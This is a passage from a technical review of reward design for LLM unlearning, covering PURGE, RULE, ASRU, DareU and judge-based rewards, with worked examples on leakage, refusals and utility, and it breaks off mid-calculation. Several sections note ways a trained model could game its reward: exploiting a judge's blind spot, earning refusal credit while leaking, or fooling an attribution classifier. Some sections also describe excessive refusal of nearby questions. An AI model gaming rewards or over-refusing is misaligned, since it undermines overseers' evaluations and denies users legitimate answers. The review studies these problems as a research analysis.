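### What a word list misses

*An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability in GRPO-based LLM Unlearning* (Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of leakage. Lexical leakage means naming the target or a recognizable variant of the name. Semantic leakage means revealing information specific to the target, with or without the name. The answer about the bullied girl contains semantic leakage but no lexical leakage. Balbastre and colleagues reused PURGE's lists for a binary reward and warned that aliases, paraphrases and related concepts may get past it. Their later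 tests found semantic leakage in models trained this way.

No formula for turning counts into a reward can solve this problem. The answer about the bullied girl and "I'm not sure" both have a count of zero for every entry, so any reward computed from these counts gives them the same score. In the PURGE paper, Zaradoukas and colleagues acknowledge that their reward doesn't directly capture paraphrases, and they suggest comparing the meanings of texts in future work.

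A developer could add "telekinesis" to the list. That would penalize this answer, but it would also penalize every harmless answer about telekinesis, and the model could still describe the plot in other words. Listing some of King's titles would also penalize harmless answers. If the list included his novel *It*, even a case-sensitive matcher would penalize any answer with a sentence beginning "It".

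Exact searches also miss near-copies. After PURGE training to forget Marie Osmond, the model called her debut single "Paper Rosie" instead of "Paper Roses". If the list contained the correct title, an exact search would still pass this answer, although a reader could easily guess the real title from it.

The list may also be incomplete for a different model. PURGE built its lists from the answers of Phi-3 Mini, and Balbastre and colleagues applied them to the Qwen2.5 family. They argue that the entries describe the person rather than the model, which seems right for names and titles. But a Qwen model may have learned facts about King that were not in Phi-3 Mini's answers, and the list would have no entries for them.

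These gaps are hard to detect with RWKU because its forget score also compares words. The PURGE-trained model answered "Stephen King" when asked what pen name the mastermind behind *The Stand* occasionally used. The reference answer is "Richard Bachman", so the response has zero recall and counts as perfect forgetting, even though it names King in reply to a question about *The Stand*. Describing King's debut novel as "the one about the telekinetic girl" instead of naming it would also score zero. Such descriptions are probably rare in the benchmark because most of its fill-in-the-blank sentences need only a word or two. They're a bigger concern in ordinary conversation, where the model can give longer answers.

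### When a graded reward adds information

Graded rewards can teach the model faster than a binary reward because they can still provide a signal when every answer in a group leaks. Such groups are common when a model almost always leaks. Suppose four of eight answers contain one match and the other four contain two. The binary reward is 0 for all of them, so the group provides no signal. The exponential reward with $\tau = 0.5$ is 0.135 for the first four and 0.018 for the others, which gives advantages of +1 and −1. This pushes the model toward answers with fewer matches, even though none of the eight is clean.

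If all eight answers are clean, both rewards are 1 for every answer and neither provides a signal. The two rewards are also equivalent when some answers are clean and the rest have exactly one match each. For example, if seven are clean and one contains a single forbidden word, the advantages are +0.38 and −2.65 with either reward, because only the split between seven and one matters. The exponential reward adds information only when the leaking answers in a group differ in their number of matches. That probably happens mostly early in training, before the only leaking answers left are those with a single match.

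As before, only the pattern of rewards matters, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels any common positive factor $k$:

$$\frac{k r_i - k\,\text{mean}(r)}{k\,\text{std}(r)} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

In the group with one and two matches, the advantages are therefore +1 and −1 for any value of $\tau$. They would still be +1 and −1 if the answers had five and six matches, with rewards of only 0.000045 and 0.000006.

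In practice, this is limited by the small constant that programs add to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. PURGE adds about $10^{-8}$, which makes almost no difference here. Balbastre and colleagues add $10^{-4}$, which would shrink the advantages for five and six matches to about ±0.16. A developer who uses a steep exponential reward should check this setting, because it can remove most of the signal the reward was supposed to add.

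The cancellation also undermines part of the theory in the follow-up. Zaradoukas and colleagues estimate that the spread of exponential rewards is proportional to $1/\tau$ and conclude that the number of training steps grows with $\tau^2$, so a smaller $\tau$ should always make training faster. But GRPO divides by that spread, so $1/\tau$ drops out of the advantages.

What $\tau$ does control is how the reward treats partial success. Take a group with one clean answer, three answers with one match each and four with five matches each. The advantages are:

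| | Clean | One match | Five matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Exponential, $\tau = 0.5$ | +2.59 | −0.13 | −0.55 |
| Exponential, $\tau = 5$ | +1.51 | +0.80 | −0.98 |

With $\tau = 5$, training reinforces answers that leak once, because they are much better than the worst answers in the group. With $\tau = 0.5$, training slightly discourages them.

Zaradoukas and colleagues tried six values of $\tau$ from 0.1 to 5 and got the best forgetting at 0.5. Forgetting was weak at 0.1, and from 1 upward it gradually worsened on gap sentences and adversarial prompts. They attribute the decline at high values to a lack of pressure on the model. Since the scale of the reward cancels, a more likely reason is that a high $\tau$ gives positive advantages to answers that still leak. At $\tau = 0.1$, two matches already reduce the reward to about $2 \times 10^{-9}$, so even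 PURGE's tiny constant would hide most of the difference between two matches and three, making the reward behave almost like the binary one.

### Twenty targets and 1,500 steps

The main experiment trained Phi-3 Mini separately on each of 20 targets, for 1,500 steps each. The main comparison uses PageRank softmax, a version of PageRank that spreads the weights more evenly over the list. The table gives the average ROUGE-L recall, on a scale of 0 to 1, and the standard deviation across targets.

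| | Gap sentences (lower is better) | Questions (lower is better) | Adversarial (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.657 ± 0.216 | 0.539 ± 0.184 | 0.629 ± 0.146 |
| Binary | 0.372 ± 0.164 | 0.365 ± 0.213 | 0.408 ± 0.167 |
| Exponential | 0.379 ± 0.185 | 0.382 ± 0.215 | 0.417 ± 0.159 |
| PageRank softmax | 0.346 ± 0.149 | 0.350 ± 0.186 | 0.390 ± 0.137 |

The exponential reward's final scores are slightly worse than the binary reward's on all three kinds of probe, even with the best of the six values of $\tau$. These scores don't support the abstract's claim that both new rewards consistently outperform the binary one.

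PageRank softmax is better than binary on all three, but the margins are small, with a difference of 0.026 on gap sentences. If the two rewards had been tested on independent samples of 20 targets, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.05. They were tested on the same targets, so a target-by-target comparison would be more sensitive, but the table doesn't include one. Zaradoukas and colleagues also tried seven versions of PageRank on these targets and put the best one in the main comparison. The best of seven would probably look somewhat better than binary even if the true average effects were equal.

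The evidence on speed is stronger. Zaradoukas and colleagues track the average percentage improvement over the original model on the three forget scores. After 100 steps, the improvement was 25.2% with PageRank softmax and 13.3% with the binary reward. PageRank softmax reached 37.1% by step 500 and finished at 40.2%, while binary training reached 37.1% only at step 1,500. The claim that graded rewards are up to three times faster comes from this comparison. The advantage is largest at the start, when groups in which every answer leaks should be most common.

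The softmax version may do so well because it can still provide a signal when every answer names Stephen King. With the original PageRank weights, "Stephen King" has a weight of 1, so any answer that names him gets a reward of 0. If all eight answers name him, the group provides no signal, as with the binary reward. The softmax function turns the weights into positive numbers that add up to 1. King's list has 61 entries in this study, so the average weight is about 0.016. An answer that names three average entries gets a reward of 0.95, and an answer that names one gets 0.98. Dividing by the standard deviation turns such small differences into full-sized advantages, so almost any difference in which entries the answers name provides a signal.

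This explanation fits the results of the other versions, although Zaradoukas and colleagues didn't test it directly. The original PageRank weights scored 0.397 on gap sentences, worse than binary, but did slightly better on questions and adversarial prompts. A version with evenly spaced weights scored 0.372, the same as binary. The worst version, which put all the weight on the highest-ranked entry, scored 0.467. For King that entry is presumably his own name, so this version is in effect a binary reward with a one-item list.

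The size of the overall improvement is less certain than the ranking of the rewards, because the scores before unlearning look odd. Fluency in RWKU is a total over all targets, and it was 33.8 before unlearning and about 132 after. The two membership inference totals also differ by a factor of about four. The most likely explanation is that the original model's scores cover five targets instead of 20. In the PURGE paper, the original model's fluency total was 133.6 and its average on gap sentences was 0.483 rather than 0.657. If 0.483 is the right starting point, the binary reward lowered the score by 0.11 rather than 0.29.

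The PURGE paper also reports a final score of 0.428 for the binary reward. The follow-up reports 0.372 with the same model and default settings. This gap between two runs of one method is about twice the gap between binary and PageRank softmax.

The choice of reward made little difference to the rest of the model's behavior. Accuracy scores on the utility tests differ by at most 0.005 between the three rewards. Recall on gap sentences about neighbor knowledge fell from 0.604 before training to between 0.458 and 0.474 after it, and on questions it fell from 0.537 to about 0.50. Zaradoukas and colleagues report that the utility scores moved by at most 0.014, but in their table the trivia score rose from 0.369 to 0.403 with the exponential reward, and truthfulness fell from 0.554 to 0.533 with the binary one. Some of this movement may come from the same problem with the starting scores.

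## Rewards for refusing, and rewards set by a judge

A word list specifies what an answer must not contain, but not what the model should say instead. A developer who prefers an honest refusal to an invented pen name, for example, has to build that preference into the reward.

### Refusal, professed ignorance and broad-topic answers

The model can refuse openly, for example by saying "I can't answer questions about Stephen King." This suits hazardous knowledge and other cases where the developer is willing to admit that a restriction exists. The reply is honest, and the user knows to look elsewhere. But Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, object that refusals reveal whose data the developer tried to remove. If a patient asks a clinic to delete her records from its chatbot's training data, a refusal that mentions her name lets strangers infer that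 she was a patient.

Claiming ignorance, as in "I'm not familiar with Stephen King", is better for the patient, because a chatbot would say the same about most people. For King it hides very little, because almost every chatbot knows who he is and the reply would look odd. The reply is also a claim about the model, and it's true only if training has removed the knowledge rather than just suppressed it.

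A broad-topic answer is the most useful reply when the user wants more than the protected details. A student who asks how King builds suspense can still learn something about suspense. Such an answer works less well when the question has one short answer, such as a pen name. It's also hard to reward, because a program has to check both that it is useful and that it reveals nothing specific to King. Balbastre and colleagues tested a reward based on a rubric, which can in principle take usefulness into account.

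### How RULE rewards a refusal

RULE trains the model to refuse or say it doesn't know, and its reward treats the two the same. The first of its two training stages is supervised refusal training on questions and fill-in-the-blank sentences about the target. Zhang and colleagues started from TOFU's list of 100 ways to say "I don't know" and had a language model add the target's name, so that "I'm not certain about that" became "I'm not certain about Stephen King". They included this stage because an ordinary model rarely refuses such questions, so reinforcement learning would have few, if any, refusals to reward.

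After the first stage, the model also refuses similar questions about other people. The second stage uses reinforcement learning to correct this. It trains the model on the forget prompts and on a boundary set of similar prompts that the model should still answer. Zhang and colleagues built the boundary set by asking GPT-4o-mini to rewrite each forget prompt about another well-known person, keeping the style, structure and length as close as possible. "What pseudonym has Stephen King published under?" might become "What pseudonym has J. K. Rowling published under?" The two prompts differ only in the name, so the model can't earn the reward by refusing every question about a novelist.

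For a completion $y$ to a forget prompt, the reward is

$$\alpha \cdot \mathbb{1}[y \text{ matches a refusal pattern}] + (1-\alpha) \cdot \mathbb{1}[y \text{ names the target}],$$

and for a completion to a boundary prompt it is

$$\beta \cdot \mathbb{1}[y \text{ matches no refusal pattern}] + (1-\beta) \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{ROUGE-L}(y, y^{\text{ref}}) > \tau].$$

Each $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, $y^{\text{ref}}$ is a reference answer, and $\tau$ is a threshold. Zhang and colleagues set $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$, so the reward for a completion is 0, 0.5 or 1.

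Suppose the model gives five answers to the question about King's pseudonym. For each answer, the table shows RULE's reward, the advantage within the group, and the binary reward from a word list containing "Stephen King" and "Richard Bachman".

| Completion | Refusal pattern | Names King | RULE reward | Advantage | Word-list reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm not familiar with Stephen King." | yes | yes | 1 | +1.60 | 0 |
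| "I'm not sure." | yes | no | 0.5 | +0.27 | 1 |
| "Stephen King has published as Richard Bachman." | no | yes | 0.5 | +0.27 | 0 |
| "He used the name Richard Bachman." | no | no | 0 | −1.07 | 0 |
| "Some novelists use a pen name to publish more often." | no | no | 0 | −1.07 | 1 |

The answer that RULE rewards most gets no reward from the word list, because it contains King's name. The broad-topic answer gets the full reward from the word list but none from RULE. RULE also gives a bare "I'm not sure" the same reward as an answer that names King and reveals his pen name. In this group, training would make that leak slightly more likely. The problem should shrink once most answers in a group are refusals that name King, because the leaking answer's reward then falls below the group's average.

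Zhang and colleagues reward the model for naming the forget target because they want it to show that it is aware of the target. Naming Stephen King does no harm when the user has already named him. But if a training prompt asks who wrote *The Shining*, the reply "I'm not familiar with Stephen King" gives away the answer and earns the full reward.

### What the refusal patterns and reference answers miss

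An answer counts as a refusal if it matches a regular expression, a text search pattern that includes phrases such as "not familiar" and "beyond my knowledge". Zhang and colleagues report that this check agrees with human labels in over 95% of sampled cases. But the word "Unfortunately," is enough for a match, so "Unfortunately, Stephen King's pen name, Richard Bachman, became public in 1985" would get a reward of 1. If such answers are rare in the samples, the check could misjudge all of them and still reach 95% agreement, and reinforcement learning can make a rare answer common.

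Most of the patterns match claims of ignorance, so the reward is higher for these than for an open refusal. "I'm not allowed to answer questions about Stephen King" doesn't seem to match any pattern, and it would earn only the 0.5 for naming him. But when Zhang and colleagues had a language model grade the helpfulness of the final answers, their instructions gave this sentence as an example of a perfect reply and "I don't know" as an example of the worst.

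For the boundary prompt about Rowling, suppose that the reference answer is "Rowling has published as Robert Galbraith" and that $\tau$ is 0.5. (Zhang and colleagues give no value for it.) A completion that repeats the reference gets a reward of 1. So does "Rowling has published as Richard Bachman", which is false but shares four of the reference's six words. The correct answer "Robert Galbraith" shares only two and gets 0.5, and "I'm not familiar with J. K. Rowling" gets 0. In a group of these four completions, the short correct answer would have an advantage of −0.30 and the false one would have +0.90. The reward is good for detecting inappropriate refusals, but it doesn't measure whether an answer is correct.

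The reward also treats the reference answer as correct. Zhang and colleagues say that the original model generated the references, though their instructions to GPT-4o-mini also ask for an accurate answer with each rewritten question. Whichever model wrote the references, training rewards agreement with any mistakes in them.

RULE's KL penalty uses the refusal-tuned model as its reference, with a weight of 0.01, ten times PURGE's default. If the reference were the original model, the penalty would work against the refusals taught in the first stage. But on boundary prompts, the penalty pulls the model toward one that refuses too often. The boundary reward, which has to overcome this pull, seems to matter a great deal. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the boundary set with prompts about another forget target, the score on neighbor knowledge fell from 73.7 to 23.6.

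Zhang and colleagues also argue theoretically that RULE makes fewer mistakes than supervised refusal training alone. They count two kinds of mistake, answering a forget prompt and refusing a prompt that the model should answer, and derive an upper bound on the combined rate for each method. For supervised training, they assume the worst possible rate of 1 for wrongful refusals, because that training includes no prompts that the model should answer. RULE's bound is lower, which makes an improvement plausible but doesn't prove it, because a method with a lower upper bound can still have a higher error rate.

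Pattern matching takes almost no compute, so most of the compute goes to generating completions and updating the model. The first stage took about two minutes per target on four A100 graphics processors, and the second took about 28 minutes.

### ASRU and models that read images

*ASRU* (Guang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar two-part reward to models that take images as well as text. The forget target might be a person in a photograph, and the model should decline questions about that person's private details.

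ASRU replaces the supervised refusals with activation steering, which changes the numbers that pass between a model's layers. The researchers showed the model synthetic faces it couldn't have seen, paired with private questions, and averaged the activations at layer 17. They subtracted the average for the forget set to get a direction that represents a lack of knowledge. They then calculated new values for a single weight matrix that shift the activations for forget-set images in this direction, while keeping those for retained images as close as possible to their old values.

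The second stage uses GRPO with pairs of prompts, one from the forget set and one from a boundary set of similar retained examples. The reward for a pair of answers is the sum of a forgetting score and a retention score, and both answers share the resulting advantage. Opposite mistakes can therefore earn the same reward. If each score runs from 0 to 1, a model that refuses both prompts gets 1 + 0, and a model that answers both gets 0 + 1. RULE avoids this tie by comparing the answers to each prompt separately.

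On Qwen3-VL 8B, ASRU lowered the ROUGE-L score on the forget set from 0.600 to 0.398, while the best of five comparison methods lowered it to 0.537. The score on retained examples fell only from 0.570 to 0.540. When Guang and colleagues replaced the whole boundary set with unrelated examples, the retained score dropped to 0.30. This supports RULE's choice of near neighbors, since the model learns little from unrelated examples about where refusals should stop.

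### A reward for disclosure and readability

Word lists and refusal patterns check the wording of an answer, whereas a judge (here, a language model that grades another model's answers) can assess its content. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used a judge to suppress models' recall of famous algorithms, to test whether the models could work them out again.

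The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gives each completion two marks. The disclosure mark $k$ is 1 if the completion reveals knowledge of the target algorithm and 0 if it doesn't. The readability mark $u$ is 1 if the completion is fluent and understandable and 0 otherwise. The reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } k = 0 \text{ and } u = 1,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the target is Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest route between points in a network. A model asked how it works might reply, "It repeatedly visits the nearest unvisited point and updates the distances to its neighbors." A list of names would probably miss this answer because it contains no names, but a competent judge would mark it as disclosure and the reward would be 0. The list would also miss a string of nonsense words, but the readability mark rules that out.

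The judge's reward doesn't favor any one of the three wanted replies. "I'm not familiar with that algorithm" and "Route planning matters in navigation and computer networks" should both earn 1. A false description of the algorithm probably would too, since it reveals nothing and reads well. Which reply the model learns depends largely on how it responds when reinforcement learning begins. Zhao and colleagues found that the original models' answers typically earned no reward, so they began with supervised training on refusal-style replies. GRPO also reinforces short answers more strongly per token, which helps brief refusals, so the method probably favors refusals over broad-topic answers.

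The reward can't detect excessive refusal, because the judge sees only answers to prompts about the target. A model that declined every question about algorithms would receive the maximum reward. To protect other abilities, Zhao and colleagues added a separate loss on general mathematics and programming problems. That should keep the model competent overall, but it protects neighbor knowledge less directly than RULE's boundary set does.

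A judge also uses far more compute than a text search, because every completion requires another model call. With eight completions per question and 1,500 steps of one question each, training would need 12,000 judge calls.

### How far to trust a judge

GRPO is somewhat robust to a harsh or lenient judge, because it only compares completions within a group, but it is much less robust to an inconsistent one. Zhao and colleagues ran their judge at a sampling temperature of 1.0, so the same answer can get different marks on different runs. If a model gives eight equally good answers and the judge wrongly fails one, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38. The group should have produced no training signal, but the grading error creates a strong one. Such errors may average out over many groups if they are random, but consistent ones will shape what the model learns.

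Guang and colleagues had three language models grade the same answers after unlearning, for evaluation rather than training. The average marks for how well ASRU's answers avoided the target knowledge were 3.04 from GPT-4o-mini, 4.60 from GPT-5.1 and 1.98 from Claude 4.5. Guang and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods is consistent across judges, but this holds only for first place, which all three gave to ASRU. On the quality of refusals, GPT-4o-mini ranked a variant of gradient ascent second and Claude 4.5 ranked it last. GRPO can cancel some differences between judges, but not differences in ranking like this one.

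Judges also make factual mistakes. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the original Llama model wrote that King's family settled in Durham, New Hampshire, when he was 11. The family settled in Durham, Maine, but the automated grader gave the answer full marks for truthfulness. A judge that misses such an error could also miss a disclosure that it doesn't recognize as true.

In the algorithm experiments, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the forget prompts and the test questions, set the reward, and then graded the final tests of forgetting. If the model being trained learned to exploit a blind spot in the judge, the same blind spot could make the forgetting look successful. An independent judge, or a human check of some answers, would make the results more convincing.

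### Rewarding answers that seem to come from elsewhere

DareU, the method in *De-attribute to Forget*, bases the reward on whose training data an answer seems to come from. It assumes that several data owners each supplied a dataset for fine-tuning and that one or more now want theirs removed. An attribution function gives each answer a score between 0 and 1 for how much an owner's data influenced it. Measuring that influence properly could require retraining the model without each owner's data, which unlearning is meant to avoid.

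Lu and colleagues therefore use an approximation. They train a small language model to guess which owner's dataset a text belongs to, and use its predicted probability for the owner who wants to leave as the attribution score $b$. The classifier stays fixed while the main model changes. The score becomes a reward through the formula

$$\max\left(-1,\ \frac{\ln(1-b)}{1.05}\right).$$

A score of 0 gives a reward of 0, a score of 0.5 gives −0.66, and every score above about 0.65 gives −1. (The program also keeps $b$ slightly below 1 because the logarithm is undefined at 1.) Lowering the score from 0.99 to 0.70 doesn't change the reward, so an answer has to become fairly hard to attribute before the reward improves.

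This reward changes over the course of an answer, unlike the others. The classifier scores the text so far at regular intervals, 15 times per answer in the main experiment on TOFU. The reward for a token is the average of the transformed scores up to that point, minus a KL penalty. PPO updates the model using these rewards, and a separate term keeps the model's output on retained data close to the original model's.

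When Lu and colleagues gave each complete answer a single reward, ROUGE-L recall on the forgotten authors was 0.631, compared with 0.407 for the version with 15 scores and 0.381 for a retrained model. This is some evidence against PURGE's argument for judging only whole completions, though PURGE uses a different reward and training algorithm.

An attribution classifier can separate answers that a word list would penalize equally, and nobody has to list the forbidden facts. One TOFU question asks which book by the invented author Edward Patrick Sullivan shows the influence of his father's work as a radiologist. The original model gave the correct title, and the classifier scored its answer 0.9998. A model retrained without Sullivan's data made up a title, "The X-Ray of Shadows", and its answer scored 0.0061. Both answers mention Sullivan and his father's job, so a list containing his name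 would penalize them equally.

The example also shows that imitating a retrained model is different from replying honestly. The retrained model invented a book instead of refusing or admitting ignorance. That may be acceptable for a fictitious author, but inventions about a real person could mislead users or harm the person's reputation.

Judging by average scores, attribution does not seem to discourage gibberish. Lu and colleagues argue that it does, because a repeated nonsense word scored 0.28 on the Sullivan question, well above the invented title. But after gradient ascent, every answer to the forget questions was gibberish, and the average attribution score was 0.013, compared with 0.324 for DareU. Because lower scores earn more reward, the broken model would do better on this reward alone. DareU produced gibberish in only about 4% of its answers, probably because of the term that preserves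 behavior on retained data, as Lu and colleagues suggest.

### Results and limits of the attribution reward

DareU did well on TOFU, where the aim was to match the retrained model. With Llama 2 7B, it cut recall on the forget set from 0.908 to 0.407, close to the retrained model's 0.381. A model trained to say "I don't know" scored 0.028, which makes it easy to distinguish from a retrained model. On retained authors, DareU's recall was 0.797, compared with 0.917 after retraining. Lu and colleagues combine the gaps from the retrained model into one score, where 1 is a perfect match. DareU scored 0.816, and the best comparison method 0.614.

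Lu and colleagues used two other attribution methods to check whether the model was forgetting or had only learned to fool the classifier used in training. A different classifier's average score fell from 0.820 to 0.423, which suggests that the change isn't specific to the training classifier. The second method detects watermarks, invisible characters that the researchers had planted in each owner's data, and its score fell only from 0.854 to 0.703. Watermarks seem hard to remove in general, since training directly against them lowered the score only to 0.772.

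DareU took 471 seconds on TOFU with one H200 graphics processor, compared with 137 for NPO and 1,224 for retraining. Its data requirement is more restrictive than its running time, because the developer needs the original data, labelled by owner, to train the classifier. A clinic that fine-tuned its own chatbot may have this data, but a developer who wants a public model to forget Stephen King usually won't.

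The method also uses resemblance to the data being forgotten as a proxy for that data's influence. If King's data were the only texts about horror in the collection, the classifier might attribute any sentence about horror to him, and training would then discourage harmless answers about horror in general. The method seems to tolerate a fair amount of random error. When Lu and colleagues added noise that cut the classifier's accuracy from 88% to 49%, the combined score fell only from 0.816 to 0.771. But consistently confusing a person with a subject could do more damage than random noise.

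DareU was less successful at making Llama 2 forget one of 20 subject categories of scientific abstracts. Recall on the forgotten abstracts fell from 0.825 to 0.456, still far above the retrained model's 0.172. A membership inference attack, scored so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, scored 0.911 before unlearning and 0.880 after, compared with 0.580 for the retrained model. Unlearning had changed what the model wrote, but an attacker could still use the probabilities it assigned to the forgotten abstracts to detect that it had trained on them.

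## Forgetting against retained utility

An unlearning method can remove too little of the target, as DareU did with the scientific abstracts, but it can also destroy knowledge the developer wanted to keep. Researchers usually use "utility" to mean what the model should retain. The term covers three different things, and a method can protect one while damaging another.

### General ability, neighbor knowledge and useful answers

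General ability is what the model can do on subjects unrelated to the target. RWKU checks it with existing tests, including MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects), BBH (reasoning problems), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and TriviaQA.

Neighbor knowledge is harder to protect, because a question about the director of *The Shawshank Redemption* shares words and context with questions about Stephen King. Cheng and colleagues therefore split training into two phases in *Machine Unlearning Under Retain–Forget Entanglement*. The first phase raises the loss on the forget set while preserving accuracy on retained examples that have little to do with it. The second adjusts the updates to limit the damage to retained examples that are close in meaning to the forget set.

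The third kind of utility is giving useful answers to questions about subjects near the target, such as how horror writers build suspense. An answer about the broad topic would serve someone asking that question well. RWKU's neighbor probes test recall of short facts, so a model could get all of them right and still give evasive replies to open questions about horror fiction.

A developer who runs only general tests can miss a loss of neighbor knowledge. After Llama 3 8B was trained with RULE, its trivia score rose slightly, from 53.7 to 54.8, while its score on neighbor knowledge fell from 87.6 to 73.7.

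### Four ways to limit the damage

The simplest setting to change is the weight of the KL penalty. PURGE applies the penalty only to answers about the target, where the original model leaks, so a higher weight mostly pulls the model back toward leaking. *Harmonizing Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning with Reward-Based Sampling* (2026), which introduced the SRRS method, sets the weight to zero for this reason.

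Boundary prompts protect neighbor knowledge more directly. When Zhang and colleagues replaced RULE's boundary set with prompts about another forget target, neighbor knowledge collapsed. The forget score still improved from 27.7 to 19.9 (lower is better), so a comparison based only on forgetting would have ranked the damaged model higher.

A developer can also add a retain loss, which trains the model in the ordinary way on text it should remember. Zhang and colleagues added one to gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO (a version of NPO that needs no reference model), using data about neighbor knowledge. Neighbor scores rose by 1.4 to 3.0 points, but forget scores got worse by 0.4 points for gradient ascent and by 6 to 7 points for NPO and SimNPO.

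Some of this loss of utility may come from the way training combines the two goals. Suppose the direction that best improves retention is (1, 0) and the direction that best improves forgetting is (−2, 3). Their sum is (−1, 3), which makes retention worse. If the developer first removes the part of the forgetting direction that opposes retention, (0, 3) remains, and the sum becomes (1, 3), which improves both. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two Task Learning Problem* (2026) tested two such corrections on hazardous biology, using SimNPO with a retain loss. The model recovered 44.6% of its MMLU performance with the plain sum, and 94% and 96% with the corrections, with comparable forgetting. These experiments didn't use reinforcement learning, but the same correction should work for any method that adds a retain loss.

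The last option is to stop training early. In RULE's training curves, later steps generally bring more forgetting and less retention, so the choice of when to stop trades one against the other. Zhang and colleagues stopped the reinforcement-learning stage after 20 steps. The drawback of stopping early is that the hardest prompts are the last to improve. *Replay What Matters* (2026) found that, late in GRPO training, most of the computation goes to easy prompts that the model already handles, while prompts near the boundary between forgetting and retaining still need training. Its method stores groups with low rewards and trains on them again, which helps most when the gap between easy and hard prompts is large.

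### PURGE on RWKU

Zaradoukas and colleagues tested PURGE on Phi-3 Mini with 20 targets, one at a time. The table shows average ROUGE-L recall, from 0 to 1, with MMLU accuracy in the last column.

| | Gap sentences (lower is better) | Questions (lower is better) | Adversarial (lower is better) | Neighbor gap sentences (higher is better) | Neighbor questions (higher is better) | MMLU (higher is better) |
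|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.483 | 0.523 | 0.601 | 0.498 | 0.538 | 0.680 |
| Prompt to forget | 0.502 | 0.514 | 0.484 | 0.566 | 0.586 | 0.672 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.467 | 0.488 | 0.584 | 0.489 | 0.539 | 0.681 |
| DPO | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.600 | 0.527 | 0.542 | 0.673 |
| Refusal tuning | 0.454 | 0.479 | 0.556 | 0.499 | 0.544 | 0.676 |
| NPO | 0.296 | 0.257 | 0.369 | 0.431 | 0.457 | 0.683 |
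| PURGE | 0.428 | 0.422 | 0.481 | 0.513 | 0.525 | 0.644 |

PURGE's forgetting is modest. After training, the model kept about 80% of its original score on direct questions and adversarial probes, and 89% on fill-in-the-blank sentences. Scores also vary a lot between targets. The score on direct questions fell by 0.101, and the standard error of that fall would be about 0.07 if the results before and after training came from independent samples of 20 people. Comparing each target's scores before and after training would be more precise, but the paper doesn't include this comparison. On adversarial probes, PURGE did no better than a prompt telling the model to act as if it had forgotten, although the prompt had almost no effect on the other two kinds of probe.

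PURGE barely changed neighbor knowledge, which is its main advantage over NPO. NPO cut the score on direct questions by half, but it also lowered the neighbor scores by 0.067 and 0.081. It's hard to say which method better balances forgetting against retained knowledge, because they stopped at such different levels of forgetting. A fairer test would stop NPO once its score on questions reached 0.42 and then compare its neighbor scores with PURGE's.

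General ability shows the opposite pattern. PURGE's MMLU score fell by 0.036, to the lowest in the table, while NPO's didn't fall at all. The abstract's claim that PURGE preserves 98% of the original utility roughly matches the drop in its average score on four accuracy tests, from 0.460 to 0.453. That average combines losses of 5% on MMLU and 6% on truthfulness with a 10% gain on trivia, so it understates the loss for a developer who cares about MMLU.

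Zaradoukas and colleagues attribute NPO's much greater forgetting to its larger forget corpus. More text probably does cover more facts, but size can't be the whole explanation, because gradient ascent used a corpus of the same size and DPO used one twice as large, and both forgot less than PURGE. NPO's learning rate was also about 33 times that of gradient ascent. Zaradoukas and colleagues add that such a corpus is difficult to acquire in practice, but the original model generated this one in response to broad requests, such as one for an autobiography of King.

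Zaradoukas and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. General ability stayed stable at every size, but the larger models scored higher on the forget probes after training. They conclude that unwanted information is harder to remove from larger models. The larger models may also have scored higher because they contained more information about the targets before training.

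On TOFU, with Llama 3.2 1B, PURGE left utility almost unchanged, at 0.5990 compared with 0.5992 before unlearning. Its forget quality, the p-value from the comparison with a retrained model, was about $10^{-19}$, up from about $2 \times 10^{-22}$ before unlearning. The best comparison method reached about $10^{-6}$. All three values are far below 0.05, so the test still easily distinguished every unlearned model from the retrained one. PURGE's high utility is weak evidence of a good trade-off here, because the model had changed so little.

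### The utility theorem

Zaradoukas and colleagues also offer a mathematical limit on the damage. Let $u$ be any utility score between 0 and 1, and let $\Delta_u$ be the change in its average over retained prompts. Their theorem is

$$\Delta_u \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta'} \,\|\, \pi_{\theta^*})},$$

where $\pi_{\theta^*}$ is the original model and $\pi_{\theta'}$ is the unlearned one. They report a KL divergence of about 0.05, which gives

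$$\Delta_u \le \sqrt{0.5 \times 0.05} \approx 0.158.$$

They interpret this limit as a relative drop of at most 16%, but it is absolute, so the MMLU score could fall from 0.680 to 0.522, a relative drop of 23%.

The proof starts with a single prompt. Two models' average scores on it can't differ by more than their total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of answers. By Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. The bound still holds when both the scores and the KL are averaged over prompts, because an average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average.

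The mathematics is correct, so the question is whether 0.05 is the right number to put in. It has to be the divergence for complete answers, on retained prompts, measured from the original model. (The proof also relies on the KL penalty to keep the divergence small, but a penalty only discourages divergence and doesn't cap it.)

#### Complete answers or single tokens

The divergence for a complete answer is the sum of the divergences at each token. PURGE's formula estimates the divergence at one token, and training programs usually average such estimates. For example, Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, for a library that does this kind of training, gives a formula that sums the penalty over all tokens and divides by the number of tokens. Zaradoukas and colleagues don't specify what their plotted values average over, but 0.05 per token seems the most natural reading.

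If so, an answer of 256 tokens has a divergence of

$$256 \times 0.05 = 12.8,$$

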